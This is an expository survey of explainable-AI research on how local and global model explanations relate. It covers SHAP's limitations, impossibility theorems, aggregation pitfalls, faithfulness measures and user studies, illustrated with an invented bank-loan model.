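Even a surrogate's fidelity is easy to interpret only for the mix of people in the sample. If the share of the bank's applicants who had recently changed jobs rose from 6 to 30 per cent, the same tree's fidelity would fall from 95 to 75 per cent, though neither the tree nor the model had changed. An auditor can avoid this surprise by reporting fidelity for each group, but must first think to divide applicants by time in the job, which the tree does not use.

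## Can results for single decisions be combined into a verdict on the whole model?

Correct explanations of single decisions can still lead to wrong conclusions about the whole model. An auditor who has correctly explained all 10,000 of a bank's loan decisions from last year could still be wrong about how the bank's model treats applicants in general. Likewise, an applicant who has read a correct description of the whole model could be wrong about why it refused her.

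A small invented model can show this. It has two yes/no features, written as 1 for present and 0 for absent, and it outputs 1 when exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise (the "exclusive or" rule). All four inputs are equally likely, so the average output is 0.5.

For the input (1, 1), the output is 0. SHAP starts from the average output of 0.5 and adds the features one at a time. Learning that the first feature is present doesn't change the expected output, because the second is still equally likely to be present or absent. Learning that the second is also present lowers the expected output to 0. The feature added first therefore contributes 0 and the one added second contributes −0.5, so averaging over both orders gives each feature −0.25. For (1, 0), where the output is 1, the same calculation gives each feature +0.25.

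| First feature | Second feature | Output | SHAP, first feature | SHAP, second feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| **Average** | | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average without signs** | | | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first feature's presence lowers the output in the first row and raises it in the second. Someone who saw only one of these explanations would get the wrong idea about the other case. The signed averages are zero, as if neither feature mattered. The partial dependence curve is flat because the average output is 0.5 whether the first feature is present or absent. Only the unsigned averages show that the model uses both features, but they don't show how.

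A model that adds 0.5 for each feature present has the same averages. Its attributions are +0.25 for a feature that is present and −0.25 for one that is absent, so the signed average is 0 and the unsigned average is 0.25. But in this model, adding a feature always raises the output. The partial dependence curve would distinguish the two models, since it rises from 0.25 to 0.75 for the additive one.

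The four local explanations and their outputs contain the whole rule, but only because the model has no other possible inputs. A model with 30 yes/no features has more than a billion possible inputs.

### From one decision to similar ones

Before an auditor can generalise from an explanation to the whole model, the explanation should at least hold for cases close to the one it explains, but it may not. Suppose a model estimates risk from debts alone and its average estimate is 20 per cent. It gives an applicant whose debts are 45 per cent of her income an estimate of 31 per cent, so SHAP attributes 11 points to her debts. She cannot infer from this whether paying some of them off would lower her estimated risk, because two models could share this average and give her this same estimate, and therefore the same attribution, even if estimates rise with debts around the 45 per cent mark in one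 model and fall in the other.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers attributions with two properties, both of which SHAP has:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline inputs.
- Linearity: if the features do not interact, each feature's attribution depends only on its own part of the model.

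The theorem also has two conditions. Some of the baseline inputs must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and the model must come from a class flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with a range of behaviours outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size normally meet the second condition.

Under these conditions, no method of using attributions to infer how a model behaves near an input can be guaranteed to do better than guessing. If a method correctly identifies a rising output at least 80 per cent of the time, whatever the model, then for some models it will correctly identify a falling output at most 20 per cent of the time. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes the model elsewhere to give the attribution any chosen value.

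The theorem does not apply to linear models, for which most attributions give the right answer, or to the gradient, which reliably describes the effect of small enough changes. It is also a worst-case result, and attributions might work better on trained networks than on the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten small networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, and changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range. They tested whether explainers could predict if increasing the feature gave a higher output than decreasing it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients, another complete and linear explainer, were about as accurate as guessing in almost all of these tests. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every explainer was about as accurate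 as guessing.

Someone with access to the model can skip the attribution and run the model on altered inputs. In an example from the paper, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether any of ten features matters locally, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90 per cent. The calculation requires a known limit on how fast the output can change. Running these tests is practical for the bank's auditor, but an applicant usually cannot run the bank's model.

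In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) approached the same problem by asking how far one explanation narrows down the possible models. Suppose a regulator knows that the bank uses a decision tree and that the tree refused the woman. Many trees fit these facts, but her SHAP values rule out every tree that would have given her different values. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if the remaining trees form a less complex set than the trees that fit before the explanation. They measure a set's complexity by how well its members can fit random labels (Rademacher complexity).

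SHAP values and the rules that Anchor produces are not informative in this sense if the tree may be arbitrarily deep. Gradients and counterfactual explanations are not informative if the regulator knows only that the model is a differentiable function. Explanations become informative when the model is known to be simple, for example a shallow tree or a function with limited slopes. They can also become informative if the developer guarantees that they hold throughout a neighbourhood of the input.

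Günther and colleagues conclude that, without such assurances, current local explanations are meaningless for regulation. That seems right for a regulator who hopes to learn about the model from them, but too strong for a person refused a loan. If she learns from a truthful counterfactual explanation that she would have got the loan with debts below 25 per cent of her income, she can act on it, even if it reveals little about the decisions on other people.

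### Average SHAP values

In practice, people combine local explanations all the time. The most common method is to take the absolute SHAP values and average them over many inputs:

mean absolute SHAP of feature i = average of |φᵢ(x)| over the inputs x

Analysts then rank the features by this number and often discard the lowest. As the exclusive-or model shows, the number does not indicate the direction of an effect or whether it depends on other features. It also conflates the size of an effect with the number of people affected. Suppose the bank's model adds 10 points to the risk of anyone who has been in their job for less than six months, which applies to 60 of 1,000 applicants. The average addition is 0.6 points, so SHAP gives time in the job +9.4 points for those 60 people and −0.6 for the rest. The mean absolute value is 1.1. A feature that raises half of the estimates by 1.1 points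 and lowers the other half by 1.1 would look equally important, though its effect on each applicant is small.

A mean absolute SHAP value can even be zero for a feature that the model uses. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed an example with two features in which every data point lies on a ring. The output varies with both features, but the SHAP value of the first is zero at every point on the ring. This is possible because SHAP combines one data point's value for the first feature with another's value for the second, and so runs the model on points off the ring. The researchers chose the model's outputs at those points so that the contributions cancelled.

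They needed an optimisation program to find such outputs, so exact cancellation is unlikely to happen by accident, but a developer could arrange it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work in which Slack and others used the same weakness to make an unfair model look fair.

Their remedy is to shuffle every column of the data independently before computing the SHAP values, so that the average covers all the combinations of feature values on which SHAP runs the model. They proved that a feature whose SHAP value is zero on all of these combinations does not influence the model's output on them, and that removing a feature with a small average has little effect. The guarantee also covers KernelSHAP, the most popular way of approximating SHAP values. However, as with permutation importance, the average now includes people who do not exist, so a feature could rank highly only because of the model's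 outputs for them. The shuffled average is therefore safer to use for discarding features than for describing how the bank treats its real applicants.

### Representative cases

An auditor can read a few well-chosen local explanations instead of averaging. SP-LIME, introduced in the same 2016 paper as LIME, selects them automatically. It first explains many inputs, using only a few features for each. It then scores each feature by summing the absolute values of its weights across all the explanations and taking the square root. Finally, it picks inputs one at a time, choosing the one whose explanation adds the most importance from features not yet covered.

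In an invented example, the importance scores are 8 for debts, 6 for missed payments, 4 for income and 2 for time in the job. One applicant's explanation lists debts and missed payments, another's lists debts and income, and a third's lists income and time in the job. SP-LIME first picks the case with debts and missed payments, which covers 14 points. The case with debts and income would add only 4 points because debts are already covered, so SP-LIME next picks the case with income and time in the job, which adds 6.

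The reader sees complete explanations with their signs, which an average would have removed. But the selection depends only on which features appear. If it used the SHAP values of the exclusive-or model, a single case would cover both features, so no other case would add anything. A reader who saw only (1, 1) would conclude that each feature lowers the output. The selection also does not show how common each kind of case is, so an explanation that applies to 60 people can appear next to one that applies to 900.

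### Local and average attributions inside a language model

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared SHAP values for single decisions with averaged ones by intervening in a model. The model was GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the language model's internal activity as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. They then trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network. Finally, they used SHAP to explain the probes' outputs.

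The researchers measured a feature's effect by ablation, which here means setting the feature to zero at layer 7 of GPT-2 and letting the model continue. They recorded how much this changed GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. For each of 100 sentences, they took the 20 features with the largest local SHAP values and the 20 with the largest average values, and checked how well each kind of value predicted the effects.

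Comparing the two on all of these features unfairly favours the local values, because they reflect which features are active in a given sentence. Many features with a large average are inactive in that sentence, and setting an inactive feature to zero does nothing. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore repeated the comparison with active features only. The table gives the average rank correlation between the SHAP values and the measured effects, where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is complete reversal.

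| What SHAP had to predict | Linear probe: local | Linear probe: average | Neural probe: local | Neural probe: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of effect, all features | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.35 | −0.22 |
| Size of effect, active features only | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Direction of effect, all features | 0.14 | −0.16 | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Direction of effect, active features only | 0.14 | −0.31 | 0.09 | −0.44 |

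With active features only, local values were no longer better than average values at predicting the size of an effect, and for the neural probe the average values were clearly better. Local values were still better at predicting the direction of an effect with both probes.

That advantage is weak evidence for local SHAP values, whose own correlations with direction were only about 0.1. Most of the gap comes from the negative correlations of the averages, probably in part because the researchers kept the signs when averaging. Xie and Al-Moubayed show that, for the linear probe, a feature's average SHAP value equals its weight multiplied by the difference between the feature's mean in 2,000 test sentences and its mean in 100 background sentences. Both samples come from the same collection, so the difference should be near zero and its sign mostly due to chance. The signed averages in the exclusive-or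 example are zero for a similar reason. The usual mean absolute value avoids this problem, but it has no sign and so could not predict direction.

The low correlations also don't necessarily mean that SHAP explained the probes badly. The ablations measured GPT-2's choice of words, and a feature that helps a probe recognise a positive sentence need not make GPT-2 more likely to write "wonderful".

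### Testing a whole set of local explanations

An evaluator can also score local explanations by whether they fit together. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, proposed two measures that start from a single input. Here f(x) is the model's prediction for input x, and x′ is another input drawn at random:

- consistency at x = the probability that f(x′) = f(x), among inputs x′ that receive the same explanation as x
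- sufficiency at x = the probability that f(x′) = f(x), among inputs x′ for which the explanation of x is true, whichever explanation they receive

This sufficiency is not the ERASER score of the same name.

Suppose an explainer gives 100 applicants the explanation "debts above 40 per cent of income", and the model refuses 95 of them. For each of those 95, consistency is 0.95. The statement is also true of 50 other applicants, who received different explanations, and the model refuses 25 of them. The model therefore refuses 120 of the 150 people whom the statement fits, so sufficiency is 0.8. Someone who read the explanation as a rule for everyone with debts that large would be wrong about one person in five.

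The global versions of the measures are averages over all inputs so, like any averaged local score, they describe the explainer rather than the model. In the exclusive-or model, for example, inputs with the same SHAP values always have the same output, so consistency is 1, the maximum. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that this is true of SHAP in general, because the attributions add up to the output minus a constant. They did not assess SHAP's sufficiency, because it is unclear which other inputs a list of attributions applies to.

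Both measures require the evaluator to find several inputs that share an explanation. The researchers proved that the mean squared error of their estimate is at most ε if the number of sampled inputs n satisfies

n ≥ (number of distinct explanations) × (12/ε) × log(3/ε)

For a tree with 2,048 leaves, each a separate explanation, guaranteeing an ε of 0.01 would require about 14 million inputs. This guarantee is very cautious. In an experiment with a tree of this size, 4,300 inputs brought the estimate to 0.9 when the true value was 1, a squared error of 0.01.

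When every input has its own explanation, no sample is large enough to measure an explainer's consistency and sufficiency. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that two explainers can give identical explanations on any finite sample even though one scores 1 on both measures and the other scores 0.5. Their own estimates fall to zero in such cases. For a classifier of film reviews, an explainer that highlighted the word with the largest weight scored 0.69 for consistency and 0.71 for sufficiency. One that highlighted the entire review scored 0 on both because no two reviews were the same, although its true scores were 1.

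SHAP values have the same problem, since two applicants rarely share the same long list of decimals. On six datasets, the estimated consistency of SHAP was between 0 and 0.03 instead of 1. Rounding the values coarsely raised the estimate to 0.95 for census data but left it at 0 for a chess dataset. With rounding, the evaluator also tests a vaguer explanation than the one the applicant received.

The scores also change with the population. When the researchers divided the census data into two groups with different shares of high earners, Anchor had the highest consistency in one group and SHAP in the other. An auditor therefore cannot assume that combined results from one bank's applicants hold for another bank's.

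### How much local explanations vary

If every applicant received the same explanation, any one explanation could represent them all. *Axiomatic Explainer Globalness via Optimal Transport* (Hill, Bone and colleagues, 2025) measures how close an explainer comes to this with a score called Wasserstein globalness. The paper treats each explanation as a point in space, so a list of ten attributions is a point with ten coordinates. It then compares the cloud of points with one spread evenly over the space, using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the points would have to move, on average, to turn one cloud into the other. After scaling, the score is 0 if the explanations are evenly spread and 1 if they are all identical.

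Explainers with nearly equal faithfulness scores can differ in globalness. When Hill and colleagues ran a version of the insertion test on images of handwritten digits, four explainers scored between 98.1 and 98.2, but the explanations from one of them, a version of SmoothGrad, varied less from image to image than the others' did. SmoothGrad averages an explanation over copies of the input with random noise added, and more noise made the explanations more alike.

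The researchers recommend choosing the more global of two equally faithful explainers, because each of its explanations covers more cases. This makes sense only if the faithfulness test can detect the detail lost. An explainer that gives everyone the same wrong attributions also scores 1. The score depends on the attributions' units too. With the ordinary distance between lists of attributions, halving them all can change the score without changing the ranking of the features. A distance based on ranks avoids this.

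A single explanation for everyone can also be wrong when the model treats groups differently. Hill and colleagues generated data in two clusters, with a different feature determining the correct label in each. SAGE gives one list of importances for the whole dataset, so it could not identify the relevant feature in both clusters. Integrated gradients gave varied explanations and identified the relevant feature most accurately. Low globalness was correct here, and an auditor would have done better to summarise each cluster separately.

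### From the whole model to one decision

A global explanation supplies the reasons for individual decisions if the explanation is the model itself. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of a small decision tree, which a person can read in full. The answers along an applicant's path through the tree are the reasons for her outcome. Even when a tree is too large to read in full, a single path may be short enough to follow.

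The path through a surrogate tree is less reliable, even where surrogate fidelity is perfect. In the earlier example, the bank's model and its surrogate both refuse the ten applicants who have high debts and less than six months in their job. The surrogate's path includes only their debts, because the surrogate ignores time in the job. If one of them paid off her debts and applied again before reaching six months in the job, the surrogate would accept her, but the model would still refuse her.

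In additive models, the inference works in both directions. The contribution of debts to one decision is the height of the partial dependence curve at the applicant's level of debt, minus the model's average output. If the curve is at 23 per cent for debts of 45 per cent of income, and the average output is 12 per cent, her debts contribute 11 percentage points, which is also their SHAP value. This no longer holds when inputs interact. In the exclusive-or model, the flat curve implies that every input contributes zero, but the SHAP values are never zero.

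*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) derives an exact relation between local and global reasons for models with yes/no features and outputs. A local sufficient reason is a set of features whose values in one input determine the output, whatever values the other features take. A global sufficient reason is a set that does this for every input. Suppose a model rejects any applicant with high debts or repeated missed payments. For an applicant with high debts, the debts alone are a sufficient reason. A global sufficient reason must also include missed payments, because they determine the outcome for applicants with low debts.

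A feature is necessary for a decision if changing it alone would change the output. Bassan and colleagues proved that every model has just one minimal global sufficient reason, which consists of the features necessary for at least one input. So a feature in this set may not be necessary for a particular person's decision. For instance, if a model refuses anyone with high debts or repeated missed payments, neither feature is necessary for the refusal of an applicant who has both.

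An auditor can prove that a model uses postcodes by finding one applicant whose decision flips when only her postcode is changed. Finding no such applicant among ten thousand doesn't prove that the model ignores postcodes, because the next applicant's decision might flip. To prove that the model never uses them, the auditor would have to check every possible input or analyse the model's structure.

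### The cost of local and global questions

Bassan and colleagues found that a question about every input takes more computation than a question about one input for some types of model but not for others. The table shows how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient reason. "Fast" means that a program can find it in a time that grows moderately with the size of the model (polynomial time). "No known fast method" means that the time may grow exponentially in the worst case.

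| | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| **For one input** | Fast | No known fast method | Probably harder still |
| **For all inputs** | No known fast method | Fast | No known fast method |

In a linear model, each feature's weight and value give its exact contribution to one decision, so a program can take the features in order, largest contribution first, and stop when the remaining features cannot change the output. This shortcut does not work for all inputs at once, because each feature's contribution changes with its value.

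For trees and neural networks, the global question has only one minimal answer, so a program can find it by trying to remove the features one at a time, in any order. A single decision can have exponentially many minimal reasons, and the order of removal determines which one the program finds. To be sure of finding the smallest, the program may have to search through a vast number of sets. For a neural network, there is no known fast way to check even one set.

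These worst-case results count every combination of feature values, including ones that no real applicant has. A fast computation also doesn't guarantee a short explanation. If a bank uses a decision tree, a program could quickly find every feature that affects the tree's decisions, but a list of 40 features would be little help to an applicant who was refused. The shortest reason for her refusal might contain only two features, and could take far longer to find.

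## Do people learn different things from local and global explanations?

A local explanation of why a bank refused an applicant should tell her which facts counted against her. Someone who reads a global explanation, such as the model's rules, should have a better idea of how it treats other people. Between 2019 and 2024, several teams gave people local explanations, global explanations or both, and compared the results. People tended to do best on questions that matched the scope of the explanation. But the researchers chose the questions, and some of the explanations nearly contained the answers.

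### Questions about single cases

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether an image classifier would label each of 40 pictures as a zebra. One group received only basic facts about the classifier, such as how often it recognised zebras. A second group also saw a global explanation, which showed how much concepts such as stripes and a horse-like shape contributed to the label "zebra" in general. A third group saw all of this and, for each picture, how much the same concepts had contributed to the classifier's output.

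| Explanation | Participants | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 69% | 6 points |
| Global | 28 | 65% | 7 points |
| Global and local | 23 | **82%** | 9 points |

Adding local explanations to the global one raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The global explanation alone seemed to lower accuracy slightly (p = 0.03), but this result would not be statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons among the three groups.

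The third group may have worked out much of the answer from the local explanations. Each score measured how much a concept added to the probability of "zebra" for the same picture participants had to judge, so high scores suggested the classifier's output was "zebra". When the classifier did not label a cross between a donkey and a zebra as a zebra, every score was zero. Hase and Bansal had avoided this problem by testing people on cases without showing them the explanations for those cases.

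The local explanations helped less when the classifier was wrong. On pictures that it labelled correctly, participants' accuracy was 84 per cent with both explanations and 66 per cent with the global one alone. On its 11 errors, their accuracy was 74 and 68 per cent, and the improvement was not significant. This may be because some participants wondered whether they could trust that a score of zero meant the output was not "zebra". These breakdowns are only a rough guide, because they do not quite fit the overall averages. In the group without explanations, for instance, accuracy was below 69 per cent on correct, incorrect and difficult pictures alike.

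Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that their task was about individual cases, many of them unusual, and so may have been a poor test of global explanations. They also had no group that saw only local explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether the global explanation contributed to the third group's success. Some participants said it did, because they gave a concept's score for a picture more weight if the concept mattered to the classifier in general.

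An earlier experiment, *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019), asked more than 160 online workers to judge the fairness of a model that predicted whether criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend. It used four styles of explanation. One global style described how much each feature counted in the model, and the other gave statistics about people in each category. One local style described which changes to a defendant's features would alter the prediction, and the other described how far similar past cases supported it.

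Participants could encounter two kinds of unfairness. Some judged a model trained on racially biased data, while others judged one trained on data that the researchers had processed to reduce the bias. The processing changed the model's weight for African American defendants from 0.177 to −0.036, where zero means no effect. Everyone also saw some defendants for whom the biased model's prediction would change if their race alone were different.

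Dodge and colleagues expected local explanations to be better at exposing unfairness towards particular defendants. They concluded that different styles of explanation may be better at exposing different problems. In *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, Radensky, Downey and colleagues (2021) summarise the result as showing that local explanations helped more with judging fairness case by case, while people considered global ones more useful for understanding the model.

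The local advantage is unsurprising, because participants could read in one of the local explanations that changing the defendant's race would change the prediction. This was the unfairness they had to find. With a global explanation, they had to work out that the defendant was close enough to the threshold for a small weight on race to change the prediction. Participants' judgments also depended on their existing views, such as whether they accepted race as a feature, and some styles of explanation seemed inherently less fair than others.

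### Questions about a whole system

Radensky and colleagues ran experiments with Semantic Sanity, a system that recommends computer-science papers. Its local explanations listed two to four terms that helped explain why it had recommended a paper. Its global explanation listed the 80 terms most closely related to a user's recommendations as a whole.

In the first experiment, 30 researchers spent up to 15 minutes improving their recommendations by giving feedback on papers and terms. Fifteen of them used the local and global explanations in turn, and the other 15 had both at once. Those with both agreed more strongly that they could explain how the system should change (p = 0.015 against global alone and p = 0.030 against local alone). But there were more than 20 such comparisons, and no result remained significant after correcting for their number. The rating also measured only how confident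 people felt, not whether they could explain the change.

Radensky and colleagues tried to confirm the result with 30 more researchers, using recommendations on topics chosen in advance. Participants identified irrelevant papers among six recommendations, then ranked three new papers as they thought the system would. Neither these scores nor the ratings differed significantly between the explanations.

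One exploratory result suggests how a global explanation could help. On the topic of misinformation on social media, the system favoured papers about the coronavirus and missed relevant papers about other subjects. The global list included "covid" among its top terms, but people with only local explanations had to compare several papers to spot the problem. People with the global explanation alone ranked the new papers faster than people with both (p = 0.018), but not significantly faster than people with local explanations alone (p = 0.135).

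This comparison is weak evidence because it involved only 22 people, the researchers had not planned it, and they did not find the same difference for their other topic, educational technology. In a follow-up with time limits, no explanation clearly made people more accurate.

Some participants who had both kinds of explanation made little use of the local ones. In the second experiment, participants with both opened an individual local explanation 2.7 times on average, versus 9.3 times for people with only local ones. In the first, 9 of the 30 participants mentioned forgetting the local explanations or rarely using them, and only one mentioned not using the global explanation. An evaluator who gives people both should therefore record which they open. Otherwise, a result for "both" may mostly reflect the global explanation.

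Radensky and colleagues also cite a study by Huber and others about agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards for their actions. The global explanation was a strategy summary, which shows how the agent behaves in selected situations. The local explanation was a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the input that mattered for an action. Participants who saw both evaluated the agents best.

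*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) gives a less favourable account of that study's local explanations, describing saliency maps as lacking. It replaces them with reward decomposition, which shows how different kinds of expected reward contributed to the agent's choice. The two accounts are compatible if the participants who saw both explanations succeeded mainly because of the summaries.

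### Which explanations people prefer

In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) compared local and global explanations of predictions about heart disease. They analysed answers from 49 people recruited online, most aged 30 or under. A local explanation gave the decision-tree rule that applied to the patient. A global explanation listed all the tree's rules for high risk and then named the one that applied, so it also contained a local explanation.

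Each participant saw both kinds, with easier and harder trees, as well as a SHAP explanation. They rated the explanations and ticked the features they thought mattered to the model. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1. The error is the share of features that participants classified wrongly.

| | Local, easier | Global, easier | Local, harder | Global, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated complete | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
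| Rated understandable | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Rated too wordy | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Error | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.30 |

Overall, people found the global explanations wordier than the local ones and made more errors with them (p ≤ 0.001 for both). Their ratings of completeness and understandability did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.42 and 0.44).

The higher error does not necessarily mean that people understood the global explanations less well, because the correct answers were different. Participants had to tick the features in the patient's rule after a local explanation, but every feature in the tree after a global one. In an example from the paper, the rule for a patient called Mr Bender uses his smoking, cholesterol, weight and drinking, while another rule in the same tree also uses HDL cholesterol. Ticking only the four features in Mr Bender's rule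 would be correct after a local explanation but would count as an error after a global one, even though those features are a sensible answer to why the model considered him at high risk.

Sivaprasad and colleagues conclude that most participants preferred global explanations. They used k-means, a clustering algorithm, to group people by their ratings and scores, and found 11 people who strongly preferred local explanations, 16 who strongly preferred global ones and 22 who leaned towards global ones. K-means always divides people into the requested number of groups, even if there are no natural divisions, so the clusters are weaker evidence than the average ratings, which show no clear preference.

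Cesarini and colleagues found a clearer preference for global explanations. They asked 42 people to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with and without explanations. Participants also rated four explanations from 1 to 5 and chose the one they trusted most, though only 39 gave a valid choice. Two of the explanations listed important words, and the other two gave rules. The table lists Anchor as local, but Cesarini and colleagues place it between local and global because each of its rules covers a group of cases.

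| | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| **Words** | LIME | Logistic regression |
| Satisfaction | 2.55 | 3.04 |
| Trusted most by | 2 people | 27 people |
| **Rules** | Anchor | Decision tree |
| Satisfaction | 2.62 | 2.96 |
| Trusted most by | 1 person | 9 people |

The global explanation did better in both formats, so people did not simply prefer words to rules. But each combination of scope and format had only one explainer, and people may have been responding to the particular words it selected. Some participants said they trusted an explanation because its words were related to films, which is a judgment of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

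Cesarini and colleagues nonetheless describe global explanations as less practical, because local ones seemed to help people classify reviews more quickly. Anchor did best on this measure. Speed is weak evidence of how well people understood the model, since anyone can classify a film review without knowing how a model would do it. They also reported only how long people took, not how often they were right.

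People surveyed in *Comparing User Perception of Explanations Developed with XAI Methods* (Aechtner, Cabrera and colleagues, 2022) rated partial dependence plots above LIME and SHAP. This is another good result for a global explanation, but format may again be part of the reason. A partial dependence plot shows a curve for a feature, while LIME and SHAP usually list contributions.

Experience may matter as well. Radensky and colleagues cite a study of data scientists by Hohman and others in which novices preferred local explanations and experts preferred global ones. This fits poorly with the heart-disease study, where most lay participants leaned towards global explanations.

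### Reading too much into an explanation

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) found that non-technical users who saw only local explanations, which cover individual cases, still formed beliefs about the model's general behaviour. The researchers observed 40 people in moderated sessions and 107 more online using a spreadsheet-like display, based on SHAP, for a model that predicted whether borrowers would default on a loan. Participants felt that they understood this behaviour less well after being tested on it.

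The "illusion of explanatory depth" is people's belief that they understand something much better than they do. It also occurs with everyday mechanical devices, so a fall in confidence does not show that local explanations are especially misleading. But generalising from SHAP values is risky even when they are correct, because Bilodeau and colleagues proved that models that respond in opposite ways to the same change can have the same attribution.

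Participants in the heart-disease study may have been overconfident in the same way. To measure understandability, Sivaprasad and colleagues asked them whether they understood how the model would behave for another patient. With the easier trees, people gave almost the same rating after seeing one patient's rule (0.71) as after seeing all the rules for high risk (0.72), even though one rule gives no information about patients it doesn't apply to.

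People also make the opposite mistake, and read information about individual cases into a global explanation. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested for both mistakes with 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw explanations of decision trees and logistic regression models that predicted the risk of chronic disease. Because these models are transparent, the researchers could ensure that every explanation was accurate.

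Each participant saw four kinds of explanation. For each one, they judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation contained the information needed to judge one statement but not the other.

| Explanation | Scope | Correct about stated information | Missing information that the other statement concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of one person's prediction as two features vary | Local | 85% | Importance of the two features |
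| List of feature importances | Global | 68% | Effect of a feature on a person's risk |
| Counterfactual explanation | Local | 53% | Importance of the features to change |
| The model itself | Global | 50% | Combined effect of features |

For example, a list of importances might show that glucose affects the model's predictions most, but not whether a higher value of any feature raises or lowers the predicted risk. So "cannot infer" was the correct response to the statement that higher BMI and insulin would raise someone's predicted risk.

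People recognised missing information most often with counterfactual explanations, but only 39 per cent answered correctly, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing at random among the three answers. Significantly fewer people answered correctly with the other three explanations, including the map and the list of importances, which people had understood best. An evaluator who tested people only on information the explanations stated would have rated those two highly and overlooked how easily they mislead.

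People who wrongly thought they could judge the missing information tended to be more confident than those who recognised that they could not. The difference was significant only for the two global explanations (the list of importances and the model itself). Showing people too few cases is therefore not the only cause of overconfidence.

Some of the errors may have had other causes. Many people believe that a high BMI raises the risk of diabetes, so they could have called a statement about it true without relying on the explanation. Others may have assumed that a researcher would not ask a question without a definite answer. Xuan and colleagues could have tested the first possibility by giving some participants the statements without an explanation.

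### Which results recur and which conflict

Studies repeatedly find that local explanations help people answer questions about the cases they explain, as with the zebra pictures and the criminal defendants. They also repeatedly find that people's opinions of an explanation are a poor measure of what they have learned from it, as with the overconfident answers in Xuan and colleagues' study.

The studies conflict on speed. In one part of the paper-recommender study, global explanations alone were associated with faster answers than global and local explanations together. In the film-review study, local explanations seemed to help more with speed. The tasks may explain the difference. Participants in the recommender study had to predict how the system would rank papers, so a list of its most important terms was relevant. Those in the film-review study had to judge a single review, and a few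 words or a rule about that review could point them to the answer.

The evidence on combining local and global explanations is also mixed. Schrouff et al. and Huber et al. found that people performed best with both, but the paper-recommender study did not confirm this advantage. People given both also receive more information, so any benefit may come from the extra information rather than from the combination.

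### Separating scope, length and question

The effect of scope is hard to isolate because local and global explanations usually differ in other ways too. Semantic Sanity showed up to four terms for a paper but 80 for the whole system. The heart-disease study used different trees and different correct answers for its local and global explanations.

The bank could run a fairer comparison by testing four explanations of a single model. Two would be local, about one applicant the bank refused, and two would be global. Each pair would have a short version with two statements and a long version with six, all in the same form. A local statement might be "Her debts added 11 points to her risk", and a global one might be "Debts above 40 per cent of income add 10 points on average". Every participant would see the refused applicant's details, the decision and one of the four explanations.

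Everyone would then answer the same two sets of questions, marked in the same way. In the first set, participants would predict the decision if some of the applicant's details changed. In the second, they would predict the decisions on other applicants. No explanation would directly state an answer. The results might look like this (all figures are invented):

| Explanation | Correct about the refused applicant | Correct about other applicants |
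|---|---|---|
| Local, two statements | 75% | 60% |
| Local, six statements | 79% | 62% |
| Global, two statements | 66% | 69% |
| Global, six statements | 69% | 75% |

Comparing only the short local explanation with the long global one would show that the local one was 6 points better for the refused applicant and the global one 15 points better for other applicants. But part of the 15 points is due to length. In the full table, the short global explanation is only 9 points better than the short local one for other applicants, and the remaining 6 points come from the four extra statements in the long global explanation. If scope made no difference, local and global explanations of the same length would get similar scores.

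Two more groups would make the results easier to interpret. One would receive no explanation, to show how well people can answer from common sense. The other would receive three local and three global statements. If this group did better than people who received six statements of a single kind, the benefit would come from combining the two kinds rather than from reading more.

The study would also need more people than most of the studies described here. For each participant, the researchers could subtract the score on other applicants from the score on the refused applicant. If this difference had a standard deviation of 20 points, they would need about 64 people per explanation, or 256 for the four main groups, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point effect of scope at each length. Radensky and colleagues had 15 people per condition in their first experiment.

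The researchers should also use several refused applicants and assign them to participants at random. An explanation of a typical refusal would probably help people predict other decisions more than an explanation of an unusual one, so a result based on a single applicant could depend heavily on which one the researchers chose.

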